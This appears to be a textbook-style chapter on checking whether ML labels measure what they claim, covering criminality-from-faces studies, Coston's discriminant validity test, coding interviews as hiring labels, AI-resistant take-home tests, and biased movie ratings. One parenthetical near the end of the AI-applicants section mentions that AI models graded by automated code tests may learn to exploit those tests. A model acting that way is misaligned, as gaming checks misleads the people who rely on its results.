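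### Checking against a criterion

The criterion used to check a label can be measured later than the label or at the same time. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes predictive validity, which is how well a measurement forecasts a later outcome, from concurrent validity, which is how well it agrees with an established measure taken under the same conditions. A company might wait a year to see how its new programmers perform, or have experts review a sample of their work now. Either takes more time or money than another test, so teams often collect the criterion for only some people, whom they should choose at random if they can.

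Broader claims need broader evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its success is reasonable evidence that it can also answer textbook questions on linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. Similarly, a year of performance reviews is better evidence that people who pass an employer's test do well there in their first year than that they are talented.

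Several things can distort the correlation with a criterion. If managers know the test scores when they rate people, the scores may influence the ratings and make the test look better than it is. If the company has ratings only for the people it hired, the correlation will usually be too low, a problem called range restriction. Noise in the ratings also lowers the correlation, but the attenuation formula can correct for that.

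A label that predicts an outcome that matters may do so for the wrong reason. The "work ethic" label from Guerdan and colleagues' interviews matched who graduated, but illness or a night job could explain part of the match. The label may also share a fault with the measure used to check it. If both the interviewers and the managers favor people who talk confidently, their scores will agree even if confident talkers do no better work.

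### Repeating the check within each group

A label can work well on average but fail for some of the people it describes. Across a whole primary school, children with bigger feet read better because they are older. If a model used shoe size as a label for reading ability, the label would seem valid for the whole school, but the correlation would nearly vanish within a single class, where the children are about the same age.

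Correlations alone can miss differences between groups. Suppose applicants in one city get coaching that adds 10 points to everyone's test score without making them better programmers. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the correlation with job performance, so the test might correlate 0.5 with performance both in that city and everywhere else. But among people with equal scores, those without coaching will be better programmers on average. So the company should also compare the average job performance of people from different groups who have the same score. Health costs fail this kind of comparison as a label for medical need, because Black and white patients with the same costs differ in their average need.

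Small groups make the check hard to interpret. With 30 people, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.17 to 0.73. Two groups of this size may therefore show different correlations by chance, or similar ones even though the true values differ.

Desai and colleagues did a version of this check by repeating their analysis separately on 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later. Their main findings held in both sets, so they are less likely to come from a quirk of one generation of models. However, passing such a check is evidence only for the groups compared, and only if the criterion is fair. If managers' ratings are unfairly low for the same people whose test scores are unfairly low, the label will seem to work equally well for everyone.

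### Negative controls and the faces of criminals

A negative control is a test for an association that should be absent if the claim is true. Coston gives the example of studies of new laws, where researchers check for an "effect" before the law came into force. If they find one, something other than the law is probably responsible. Negative controls may need no new data, but someone has to think of a rival explanation and design a check that would expose it.

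Wu and Zhang trained models to tell criminals from other people by their faces, and defended the experiment in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016). They used 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 without facial hair or scars. Police sources supplied the 730 photographs of criminals, and the researchers collected the other 1,126 from the internet. Their best model was right 89.5% of the time, whereas labelling every man a non-criminal would have been right 61% of the time.

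In one control, Wu and Zhang gave the photographs random labels and retrained the models, and accuracy fell to 48%. This is good evidence that the models hadn't simply memorized a small set of pictures. But random labels break the link with the source of the photographs as well as the link with crime, so a model that had learned only to recognize police photographs would show the same drop. In another control, they added visible noise to the pictures to hide traces of particular cameras, and accuracy fell to 77%, but noise of that kind doesn't remove a facial expression.

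Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from a university course, offers facial expression as a rival explanation for the differences Wu and Zhang reported between criminals and non-criminals. Wu and Zhang found that the angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth was about 20% smaller in the criminals, and that their upper lips were more curved. Smiling moves the corners of the mouth apart and straightens the upper lip. People also tend to pick flattering pictures for a company website, but not for a police notice. In Wu and Zhang's six published sample photographs, the criminals seem to frown and the others seem to smile faintly.

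Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for smiles, though not for subtler differences such as a relaxed or a strained face. Their Chinese colleagues saw the non-criminals as more relaxed, not as smiling. Their reply doesn't answer the objection, because a relaxed expression could also come from the occasion of the photograph. Wu and Zhang also conceded that they couldn't control for social and economic status, and expected accuracy to drop if they did.

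Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, tested whether a model was detecting criminality or the source of the photographs. They took 1,721 police mugshots, labeled "criminal", and 1,721 pictures from a public collection of faces, labeled "non-criminal", and trained a simple model on 60% of them. It was 95.9% accurate on the other 40%. They then gave it 689 pictures from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction. The model labeled 63% of these people criminals, so its earlier accuracy showed only that the two original collections looked different.

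This shows that the published accuracy can be explained without any link between faces and crime. It doesn't prove that Wu and Zhang's model worked the same way, since Bowyer and colleagues used different pictures and took fewer steps to make them uniform. Wu and Zhang could have run a more direct control on their own data by checking whether a model could tell apart two groups of criminals, the 330 from published notices of wanted suspects and the 400 from a city police department. If it could, it would be responding to something other than whether a man was a criminal.

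Bowyer and colleagues suggest rejecting any study of this kind in which the images for each label come entirely from a different source. Researchers who still want to look for a link between faces and criminality could compare identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or two similar people cropped from the same group photograph. Standardizing the photographs can also lower accuracy. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* reports that people guessed social class with about 57% accuracy from dating-site photographs, but only 51.5% from photographs taken under standard conditions.

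The label would be in doubt even if the photographs were perfect. A mugshot records an arrest, and a conviction records a court's decision, which may depend on how the defendant looked. Wu and Zhang later called treating convictions as ground truth "a serious oversight". They also pointed out that their model would be of little use on the public. If 0.36% of people are criminals, and the model flags 89% of criminals and 7% of everyone else, only about 4.4% of the people it flags will be criminals.

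### Coston's test for predicting the wrong thing

Coston turned the idea of a negative control into a statistical test for models that predict yes/no outcomes. The team names at least one acceptable outcome and one that the model shouldn't be predicting, such as race. It then takes these steps:

1. Calibrate the model's scores separately for each outcome. Using people set aside for this purpose, work out what probability of each outcome goes with each score. The same score might mean a 60% chance of good grades and a 95% chance of being white.
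2. For every person in a separate evaluation set, compute a loss for each outcome. This is a penalty that grows as the calibrated probability gets further from what was true of that person.
3. Rank each person's losses, so that the best-predicted outcome comes first.
4. Average the rank of the unacceptable outcome over everyone. Then shuffle the losses within each person many times to see how often chance alone would place that outcome so far down.

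If chance would rarely produce this result, the model passes, and Coston says it has discriminant validity with respect to that outcome. When there is only one acceptable outcome, the test compares the two losses directly. Calibration matters because a model's scores can carry information about race even if they would be poor predictions of race when read as probabilities. For example, if a model predicts whether students will get above-median grades, its scores might cluster around 50% because half the students do, even though nearly all the high scores belong to white students.

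Coston tried the test on data about American law students. A standard statistical model, logistic regression, used admission-test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether someone's first-year grades would be above the median. A second model had extra training meant to remove information about race. Their scores had these correlations with five outcomes:

| Model | First-year grades | Overall grades | Passing the bar exam | Race | Gender |
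|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Trained to remove race | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The logistic model's predictions correlated more strongly with race than with the grades it was trained to predict. The test established the model's discriminant validity for gender but not for race. Gender was the worst-predicted outcome for 46% of the students, and race was the best-predicted for 91%. The second model also failed the test for race, although its predictions correlated less with race than with grades or the bar exam.

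A model that fails the test may still be sound. The test limits the chance, usually to 5%, of passing a model that predicts the unacceptable outcome at least as well as the acceptable ones. It doesn't limit the chance of failing a sound model, which can be high when there are few people in the evaluation set. Coston also tested COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The test did not establish discriminant validity for race, but the p-value of 0.0255 was too close to the threshold of 0.025 to support a strong conclusion.

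The law-school result has a different weakness, because 93% of the students in the data were white. Without knowing anything about individual students, one could give each a 93% chance of being white, and the penalty on the usual logarithmic scale would be only 0.07 for every white student. Giving everyone a 50% chance of above-median grades carries a penalty of 0.69 per student. Race would therefore look better predicted than first-year grades for every white student, even if the model's scores were random. Calibration doesn't remove this advantage. Coston attributes the second model's failure to information about race that calibration brings out, but the high share of white students could be enough to cause it.

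Other evidence supports the concern about the logistic model. Its AUC, which doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, was 0.89 for race, 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.50 for gender, which is no better than guessing. The test doesn't settle whether the concern applies to the second model. A team that uses the test should also compare each loss with the loss from giving everyone the same probability, to see how much the model's scores add.

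A pass also covers only the unacceptable outcome that the team named, and it assumes that the acceptable ones are good proxies. For example, a model could predict re-arrest much better than it predicts race even if re-arrest is a poor record of who committed crimes. When a model keeps failing on a large evaluation set, Coston advises reconsidering the choice of label. Adjusting the model until it passes would make the test meaningless, because a team that tries enough versions will eventually pass by luck.

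## Coding tests as a label for strong candidates

Many software companies ask applicants to solve a programming problem as a test. If a company trained a screening model on the label "passed the test", it could write its claim as "Among applicants for this job, those who pass the test will do better work in their first year than those who fail. We want to know this so that we can decide whom to hire."

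Coding tests vary a lot, so evidence about one kind may not hold for another. In a whiteboard interview, the applicant writes code by hand and explains it while an interviewer watches. In an online challenge, software checks whether the code gives the right answers. A take-home test lets applicants work for a few hours with their own tools.

### What a pass leaves out

A typical coding challenge asks for an efficient solution to a small, self-contained problem. For *A theory on individual characteristics of successful coding challenge solvers*, researchers at the University of Stuttgart gave 32 software engineering students three such problems. For the easiest, students had 15 minutes to write code that finds matching pairs of numbers in a list. Each problem came with a full description, a fixed template for the answer and an example of the expected output. The students worked alone, and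 the researchers judged whether the code was correct and how fast it would run.

Engineers rarely get problems as tidy as those in coding tests. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (Romaniuk, 2026) lists maintaining old code and developing software with other people among their routine tasks. An engineer may spend a morning working out what a colleague's code does before changing it, or may decide that a requested feature isn't worth building. Someone could be excellent at all of this and still be slow at test problems such as finding pairs of numbers.

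*Towards Evidence-Based Tech Hiring Pipelines* (Brown and Vaishampayan, 2025) recounts the well-known case of Max Howell, whom Google rejected after he failed to invert a binary tree, a standard exercise, on a whiteboard. More than 90% of Google's engineers used Homebrew, a program he had created for installing software. Howell had clearly built something useful, but one case can't show how often such tests reject good engineers, or whether he would have done well in that job.

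The Stuttgart students with higher grades and more programming experience did better on the problems, as an employer would hope. The more conscientious students, meaning the more careful and organized ones, did worse. That would be a bad sign for the test if it held up, because conscientious people tend to do slightly better at work. But with 32 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, and the researchers explored many characteristics at once, so some of their results may be due to chance.

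The content of the questions may be less of a problem than engineers think. Romaniuk reviewed 945 publicly available practice questions and judged that most test knowledge that could plausibly be useful in an ordinary software project. This suggests that much of the trouble comes from the conditions under which applicants have to answer, though it doesn't show that the answers predict anyone's performance.

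### Nerves, rehearsal and time pressure

*Does Stress Impact Technical Interview Performance?* (Behroozi, Shirolkar and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial that tested the effect of those conditions on 48 computer science students. Half of them worked on a problem at a whiteboard, explaining their thinking aloud while an interviewer watched. The other half worked on it at a whiteboard alone in a private room and didn't have to explain anything. The problem was to find the longest stretch of a text in which no character appears twice. The researchers scored each solution on correctness and efficiency.

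The watched group performed less than half as well as the private group and showed more stress. Chris Parnin, one of the researchers, told SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, that nearly twice as many students failed when someone was watching. *Tech Sector Job Interviews Assess Anxiety, Not Software Skills*, a press release from the researchers' university, NC State, reports that all the women in the watched group failed and all the women in the private group passed. The watched group included only five women, and firm conclusions would need a larger sample, according to the release.

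The trial doesn't fully support the headline of that release. If being watched lowered everyone's score by the same number of points, the best programmers would still score highest, and the company could lower its pass mark. Being watched makes the label less valid if it lowers some people's scores much more than others' for reasons that don't matter in the job. This seems likely, since people differ in how nervous they get, but the trial can't show how large the problem is. Each student took the test in only one setting, so nobody knows whether the students who did well in private would also have done well in front of an interviewer. The trial also didn't track how any of the students later performed in a job.

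In the original trial, only the watched students also had to talk while they worked. *Asynchronous Technical Interviews* (Behroozi, Parnin and Brown, 2022) compared the recordings of those 24 students with recordings from 24 graduate students who captured their screens and voices while solving a problem alone. The students who recorded themselves explained their thinking more clearly, and their code was at least as good. This suggests that applicants can explain their work without an audience and do no worse. But these students also solved different problems, typed their code on a computer, and had up to an hour instead of 30 minutes, so the comparison is much weaker evidence than the original trial.

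Rehearsal is another reason two equally good engineers can get different results. NC State reports that many applicants spend weeks or months training for the interview, which favors people who have the time. The training can also help outside interviews. The Stuttgart researchers describe a data structures course in which students who practiced interview questions did slightly better in the final exam than students who worked on longer assignments. But a company that sees only the result can't tell whether an applicant passed because of general skill or because they had recently seen a similar question.

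Romaniuk also surveyed engineers and hiring managers about how interviews have changed since 2005. The 911 people in the final sample remembered interviews becoming longer and more burdensome. The survey asked four questions about how far interviews had drifted from real work, and every respondent gave the same answer to all four within each period. 911 people are unlikely to have done that independently, so these results deserve little weight.

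Time limits reward speed. Speed has some value at work, but few engineers have to finish a piece of code in 15 or 30 minutes. An applicant who checks an answer twice may run out of time. Time pressure can also make applicants more anxious, according to Brown and Vaishampayan. Interviewers often set these limits for convenience, because their own time is limited.

### Checking a test when only the people hired have ratings

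A company can check how much all this matters by comparing test scores with later job performance, but it will have performance ratings only for the people it hired. If it hired mostly high scorers, their scores will be close together, and those small differences will matter little compared with everything else that affects their work. The correlation between scores and ratings will therefore be lower than it would be among all applicants, a problem called range restriction.

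If the company chose people by their scores and still has the scores of everyone who applied, it can estimate the correlation among applicants:

corrected r = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the people hired, and U is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the applicants' scores divided by that of the hired people's scores. If r is 0.20 and U is 1.5, the corrected correlation is 0.30 / √1.05, or about 0.29.

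The formula comes from splitting job performance into a part that moves with the test score and a remainder. If the spread of performance among the people hired is 1 and the correlation is 0.20, the first part has a spread of 0.20 and the remainder has a spread of √(1 − 0.20²) = 0.98. Among applicants, scores vary 1.5 times as much, so the spread of the first part grows to 0.30 while the remainder stays at 0.98. The total spread is then √(0.30² + 0.98²), or about 1.02, so the correlation among applicants is 0.30 / 1.02, or 0.29.

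This works only if, at every test score, an extra point goes with the same improvement in performance, and the part of performance that the score doesn't predict varies by the same amount. The company can check both conditions among the people it hired, but has to assume them for everyone else.

The formula doesn't work for a pass/fail label if the company hires only people who pass. Everyone with a performance rating then has the same label, so there is no correlation to correct. The company would need the scores behind the label, or ratings for some people who failed.

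### How well work samples and interviews predict performance

In hundreds of studies, psychologists have measured how well selection methods predict job performance. For many years, the standard summary was Schmidt and Hunter's, published in 1998. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined the evidence and lowered most of the estimates. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), by the same researchers, compares the old and new figures, some of which are in the table. A work sample is a test in which the applicant performs part of the job, and a structured interview puts the same questions to everyone and scores the answers by fixed rules.

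| Method | Schmidt and Hunter's estimate | Sackett and colleagues' estimate | Value exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

The estimates are correlations between the result of the selection method and job performance. If both follow a bell-shaped curve, a correlation of 0.33 means that when two applicants take the test, the one with the higher score will be the better worker about 61% of the time. With a correlation of 0.54, it would be 68%. A correlation of 0.33 can still be useful to a company with many applicants, but judgments about individuals will often be wrong.

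Many of the old estimates were too high because researchers had overcorrected for range restriction. In some studies, researchers test applicants and wait to see how the successful ones perform. But in about 80% of studies, they test people who already work for the company. Those people got their jobs in some other way, such as through an interview, so their test scores are usually almost as spread out as applicants' scores.

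Sackett and colleagues calculated that if a company hires the top half of its applicants by test score, the spread of the scores falls to 60% of what it was. If it instead hires the top half by another method that correlates 0.5 with the test, the spread falls only to 92%. In the formula above, the first figure raises a correlation of 0.20 to 0.32, and the second only to 0.22. Earlier researchers could measure range restriction only in studies of applicants, but they applied the same large correction to every study.

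The old figure of 0.51 for structured interviews began as an average correlation of 0.28 across the studies. Correcting for unreliable performance ratings raised it to 0.37, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. The second correction relied on information about range restriction from only 14 of 245 studies. Sackett and colleagues dropped that correction and averaged the 0.37 with 0.45 from a newer set of studies.

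The figure for work samples fell for a different reason. Sackett and colleagues replaced the old 0.54, from a 1974 review, with a figure from a 2005 analysis of 54 studies, 53 of which tested current employees. The average correlation in those studies was 0.26, or 0.33 after correction for unreliable measures of performance. Neither the 2005 analysis nor Sackett and colleagues corrected it for range restriction, so 0.33 may be slightly too low. It would rise only to 0.36 even with the largest average restriction that Sackett and colleagues consider plausible.

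Sackett and colleagues also collected reactions from others in their field. One reviewer asked why they hadn't published the paper 40 years earlier. Some practitioners were relieved, because they had never been able to match the old figures in their own companies and had wondered what they were doing wrong. Others were disappointed, or worried about having to tell clients that they had overstated the value of their tests. Sackett and colleagues reply that most employers combine several methods, and that the average validity of such combinations falls only from 0.51 to 0.47. This account comes from the researchers themselves, so it may not represent their critics fairly.

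These figures are averages over many kinds of jobs, and probably few of the underlying studies involved programmers. It is also unclear which row of the table a coding test belongs in. A take-home task that resembles the job is a work sample, but a puzzle about binary trees may be closer to a test of job knowledge or general mental ability. Brown and Vaishampayan found little research on whether take-home tests and other alternatives to the usual interview work any better, and say that technology companies rely mainly on intuition when they hire. A company will probably have to study its own test to learn how well it works.

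On average, Black candidates score 0.67 standard deviations lower than white candidates on work samples, compared with 0.23 in structured interviews. These gaps alone don't show whether the scores are fair, so the company should also check whether people from different groups who had the same score go on to perform equally well.

### Supervisors' ratings are also a proxy

Most of these studies measure job performance with supervisor ratings, which are themselves a proxy and not a very reliable one. When two supervisors rate the same employee, their ratings correlate at only about 0.5 to 0.6. The average is 0.48 for complex jobs, which probably include software engineering.

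A company could in good faith quote different corrected correlations from the same work-sample studies, because the correction depends on the reliability assumed for the performance measures. Sackett and colleagues assumed a reliability of 0.60 for supervisors' ratings in most of their estimates. If all the performance measures in the work-sample studies had a reliability of only 0.48, the observed correlation of 0.26 would become 0.38 after correction, not 0.33.

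The correction does not remove mistakes that supervisors share. For example, they may all favor engineers who fix urgent failures and overlook those whose code rarely fails. A company can reduce this risk by asking experienced engineers to review work samples without knowing who wrote each sample or how that person scored.

### The contest winners at Google

Range restriction makes a useful test look weaker than it is, and selection can even make it look harmful, as in a story about Google that programmers have repeated for years.

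Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Google, said in a talk that the company had applied machine learning to its own hiring. He was surprised to learn that winning programming contests was a negative factor for job performance. He suggested that contest winners were used to producing solutions quickly, while the job rewarded people who slowed down and made sure their work was right.

Many people took this to mean that contests make bad engineers. The blog post *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) objected that the negative correlation can't hold in the general population, because most people can't code at all. Google's data covered only people it had hired, and this kind of selection can produce a negative correlation that doesn't exist in the general population, an effect called Berkson's paradox.

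Suppose every applicant has a contest score and a score for other job skills. The two scores are unrelated, and each is spread evenly between 0 and 100. A company hires everyone whose scores add up to at least 150, which is one applicant in eight. An applicant with a contest score of 50 is hired only with a perfect 100 for other skills, while one with a contest score of 100 needs just 50. The people hired with a contest score of 100 therefore have other scores ranging from 50 to 100, with an average of 75. Among everyone hired, each extra contest point goes with half a point less for other skills, on average. Since both scores are equally spread out in this group, their correlation is −0.5.

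Bartholomew Furrow, the former engineering lead for Google's programming contest, Code Jam, explains the same thing with basketball in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*. He imagines a team owner who uses scouts to find half of the players and fills the other places with the highest jumpers in the country. Jumping helps in basketball, but the high jumpers will be the worst players on the team because the owner gave jumping too much weight. Furrow thinks Google gave contest results too much weight in the early 2000s. He got an internship there after one phone interview, with a physics degree, a good Code Jam result and no experience.

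If this explanation is right, the negative result was useful only to Google. It would mean that Google should have given contests less weight, but it wouldn't show that employers are right to ignore them. If Google had given contest results the right weight, contest winners would have performed as well as other people with equally strong applications.

Furrow also criticizes the study's data for giving the same label to the winner of a major contest and to someone who had lost in a regional round, so the model couldn't learn anything about being good at contests. The model also used many overlapping facts about each person, which makes the score for any one fact hard to interpret. For example, Furrow once worked on a model that predicted clicks on advertisements, and it lowered its prediction when the user and the advertiser were both in Germany, possibly because it had already raised the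 prediction for German users who saw a German word in the advertisement.

The correlation may have been due to chance. In a later online discussion, a commenter whom other participants identified as Norvig apologized for the confusion and wrote that the correlation had appeared in a small early data set and gone away when Google collected more data. Contest winners are rare, and a company that checks 200 rare traits unrelated to performance should expect about 10 to pass the usual 5% test for significance by chance. It is then easy to think of a reason for each one, as Norvig did and as the people who proposed Berkson's paradox may have done.

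Contests could still be useful for hiring, even though the corrected result is a correlation of zero among the people Google hired. The correlation could be positive among everyone who applied, because people with poor contest results probably needed other strengths to be hired.

### When applicants can use AI

AI has made coding tests harder to interpret, because a program can now write much of the code. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026), Tristan Hume, an engineer at Anthropic (which develops the Claude models), describes how this affected his take-home test. More than 1,000 applicants for jobs in performance engineering, which means making code run faster, have taken the test since early 2024.

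Hume tried to avoid the usual faults of coding tests. Applicants had four hours to speed up a program for a simulated computer chip, a task that resembled the real work. They used their own tools, and nobody watched them. He left out problems that depend on a single insight, and allowed applicants to use AI because they would use it on the job.

Hume says the test was predictive. One applicant in the first batch scored far above the rest, and soon after starting work he found a way around a bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from university and had little else on their résumés. These stories are encouraging, but Hume doesn't give a correlation between test scores and job performance. Anthropic also knew the scores when it judged people's work, and it can't know how the applicants it rejected would have done.

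By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have scored higher if they had handed the whole task to Claude. Claude Opus 4 then outscored almost every human within the four-hour limit. Hume found where the model began to struggle and started the second version of the test there. He also cut the time limit to two hours, mainly because scheduling four hours was delaying hiring by weeks. The second version lasted several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best score any human had reached in two hours. That person had used an earlier Claude model heavily.

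By then, the label's meaning had changed. In early 2024, a high score was mainly evidence of an applicant's own skill. By the time of Opus 4.5, it could mean that the applicant had given the task to Claude and waited. If everyone did that, all the scores would be close to what Claude achieves alone, and they would be almost useless for telling applicants apart.

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI, but he didn't want to because a ban is hard to enforce and people use AI in the job itself. Others suggested passing only candidates who did much better than Claude alone. Hume expected this to fail because candidates spend about half of the two hours understanding the problem, and by then Claude would be far ahead.

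Hume first tried a harder problem from his own work, but Claude solved it, probably because many engineers had written about similar ones. He then designed a set of puzzles for an imaginary computer with a tiny and very restrictive set of instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he gave it, and his colleagues could still outperform it. These puzzles became the third version of the test. Hume regrets that the test no longer resembles the job.

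So far, scores on the new version match the quality of applicants' past work, and one of Hume's most capable colleagues has beaten every applicant. Both are good signs, but neither shows how well high scorers will perform at Anthropic. Hume says the team's work is now largely difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that they are correct and simplifying Claude's code, and he finds these skills hard to test objectively in a short time. The puzzles measure something people could do better than one particular model, and that may not be what the job requires.

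Anyone who trains a model on results like these should record which version of the test each person took, when they took it, and which AI tools they could use. Otherwise the same label will cover three different tests and several generations of AI. (Developers also use automated tests to grade code that AI models write, and there the model itself may learn to exploit the test.)

Others have proposed going back to realistic tasks and letting applicants use AI openly. Brown and Vaishampayan mention watching how people use AI tools during an interview. Romaniuk suggests building the test from tickets, the small tasks in a team's backlog, and letting applicants use their normal tools. The employer would limit the number of sessions and stop once it had enough evidence to decide. This test would include some of the work that puzzles leave out, such as reading existing code. But Romaniuk has yet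 to evaluate this design, and a realistic task that Claude can finish alone would bring back the problem that made Hume abandon realistic tasks.

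## Movie reviews as a label for taste

People treat a movie's star rating as evidence of the tone of the written review, how much the writer enjoyed the movie, and what the writer will want to watch next. The rating looks like a better label than a coding test because it comes from the one person who knows whether they enjoyed the movie. But a model can predict the tone of a review very well and still be almost no help in deciding what to recommend.

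### The tone of a review

*Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011) introduced the best-known collection of labeled movie reviews, in which the labels are about tone. It has 50,000 reviews from IMDb, a website where people rate movies from 1 to 10 stars. According to the notes that come with the data, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, a review is "negative" if its writer gave the movie 4 stars or fewer and "positive" if the writer gave it 7 or more. The set leaves out reviews with 5 or 6 stars, and half of the labeled reviews are positive. The training and test reviews cover different movies, so a model can't do well just by memorizing which titles people liked.

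Current models score very high on this test. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) tested 12 language models on whether each of 10,000 test reviews was positive or negative. The weakest model matched the label 91.8% of the time, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, 96.4%. The models tended to miss the same reviews, so combining their answers hardly helped. The researchers blame ambiguous reviews, such as sarcastic ones. Some of the labels may also be at fault, because they come from the star ratings rather than the text. If someone writes a page of complaints about a movie they loved and gives it 8 stars, a model that correctly reads the tone as negative will be marked wrong.

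These scores support the claim that the models can tell clearly favorable reviews from clearly unfavorable ones. A film studio could use such a model to sort its reviews, but it would still have to check how the model handles lukewarm ones, because the test contains none.

We can learn little about taste from the scores. One reviewer in the dataset disliked *Volcano*, a 1997 disaster movie, for being too hard to believe, but added "I much preferred Dantes Peak", another volcano movie from the same year. The review is labeled "negative", though this person might enjoy a third volcano movie. Taste is a pattern in what one person likes across many movies. The dataset's file names give each review's number and star rating but not its reviewer, so researchers can't use them to group one person's reviews and look for a pattern.

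### The same person can give a different rating

Recommender systems, the programs that suggest what to watch or listen to, use many ratings from each person. Developers usually test these systems on held-out ratings and treat each one as the right answer, but people don't always give the same rating when they rate something again.

*Assessment of Prediction Techniques* (2017) reports an experiment in which people rated the same movie trailers several times. Only 27% of participants were consistent, and 49% gave three or more different ratings to the same trailer. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017) reports a similar experiment in which 35% were consistent and only 15% gave three or more different ratings. Ratings varied more in the first experiment, but in both, most people changed a rating at least once.

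People's inconsistency in rating the same movie limits how accurately a model can predict their ratings. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* uses the term "magic barrier" for the lowest error we can expect from any recommendation algorithm. Suppose a person's ratings of a movie vary around their usual opinion with a standard deviation of 0.6 stars. A model that predicted the usual opinion exactly would still typically miss the actual rating by about 0.6 stars. A team can estimate this figure by asking people to rate the same movies twice. Because both ratings vary, the differences between them have a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85 stars, which the team divides by √2 to get 0.6. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, the estimate will be too low.

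Once a model's error is close to the barrier, more work on the model is mostly wasted. Small differences between models also become hard to trust, because the ranking might change if the same people rated the same movies again. Having millions of ratings shrinks these chance differences but doesn't lower the barrier.

This kind of noise is the smallest problem with ratings. It largely averages out when a system has many ratings from one person, and some settings have little of it. A study of an online radio service, described below, found about 1,700 cases in which someone had rated the same song both in normal use and in a survey, and the two ratings usually agreed well.

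### People rate what they chose to see

A bigger problem is selection bias, because most people avoid movies they expect to dislike and so never rate them. Measuring how much this matters requires ratings of things people didn't choose.

*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) uses music ratings that the researchers collected in 2006 from Yahoo's LaunchCast radio service. Each participant rated ten songs picked at random from a set of 1,000 and could listen to a 30-second clip of each. The researchers compared these ratings with the ones that 5,400 of the participants had already given while using the service. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs.

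They then used a group of 400 participants to estimate the chance that the service had a rating for a song, depending on what the person thought of it:

| Rating the person would give | Chance that the service had the rating |
|---|---|
| 1 star | 1.4% |
| 2 stars | 1.1% |
| 3 stars | 2.7% |
| 4 stars | 6.3% |
| 5 stars | 22.5% |

However, about 78% of participants said they rated songs they hated "very often", compared with 37% for songs they felt neutral about and 94% for songs they loved. If they did, there should have been many one-star ratings. LaunchCast probably rarely played people songs they would hate, because it used their ratings to decide what to play. Ratings were therefore missing both because listeners chose not to rate some songs and because LaunchCast didn't play them others.

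This had a large effect on predictions. A model that ignored the reasons for missing ratings was off by an average of 1.21 stars on the random songs, while a similar model that used the percentages in the table was off by only 0.71. When the second model had to learn the percentages itself, with only a rough guide to them, it still beat the first, but by much less. The ratings from the 400 people were therefore very useful, even though there were few of them.

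An ordinary held-out test would have missed the problem. Marlin (2009) explains in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* that if developers train and test on items that people chose for themselves, the biases in the two steps cancel out. In the radio study, making the first model more complex improved its fit to the self-chosen songs but slightly worsened its predictions for random songs. Marlin recommends collecting a test set of ratings for randomly selected items. This is easy with 30-second clips but hard with movies, because few people will watch ten chosen at random.

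### Giving rare ratings more weight

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) offers a remedy that doesn't require everyone to rate random items. The paper imagines horror fans who would give every horror movie five stars and every romance one star, and romance fans who would do the opposite. Both groups mostly rate movies they like, so the data contain very few one-star ratings and will rarely show that a system is wrong to recommend romances to horror fans.

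The remedy is to count each rating in proportion to how unlikely it was to appear. Suppose people rate 20% of the movies they would love and 2% of those they would hate. Each rating of a loved movie stands for 5 movies, and each rating of a hated one stands for 50. To estimate a model's average error over all movies, we calculate

estimated error = sum of (error ÷ chance of being rated) ÷ number of all person–movie pairs

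where the sum covers only the ratings we have. If a rating has a 2% chance of appearing, its error enters the sum 2% of the time and counts 50 times when it does. On average it therefore contributes exactly the right amount.

Schnabel and colleagues tried this on partly artificial data in which they knew how everyone would rate every movie. They revealed about 5% of the ratings and compared two sets of predictions. One set gave five stars to many movies that people would rate one star. The other did the same for movies that people would rate four stars, which is a much less harmful mistake.

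| Predictions | True average error | Ordinary estimate | Reweighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-star movies predicted as five | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Four-star movies predicted as five | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The ordinary estimate made the worse predictions look about 16 times better than the others, when their error was really four times as large. The reweighted estimates were correct on average.

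In that experiment, the researchers set each rating's chance of appearing themselves. A service knows these chances only if it decides at random what to show people. When people choose their own movies, the service has to estimate the chances. Reweighting also requires every rating to have had some chance of appearing. If horror fans never watch romances, there are no romance ratings from them to reweight. Ratings that were very unlikely to appear also get so much weight that a few of them can change the result a lot.

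Confounding is a problem here too, for example when a friend with similar taste persuades someone to watch a movie that they then enjoy and rate. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) shows that reweighting remains biased in such cases, and proposes correcting the bias by including in training a small number of ratings for movies that people didn't choose themselves.

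### Strong feelings and earlier votes

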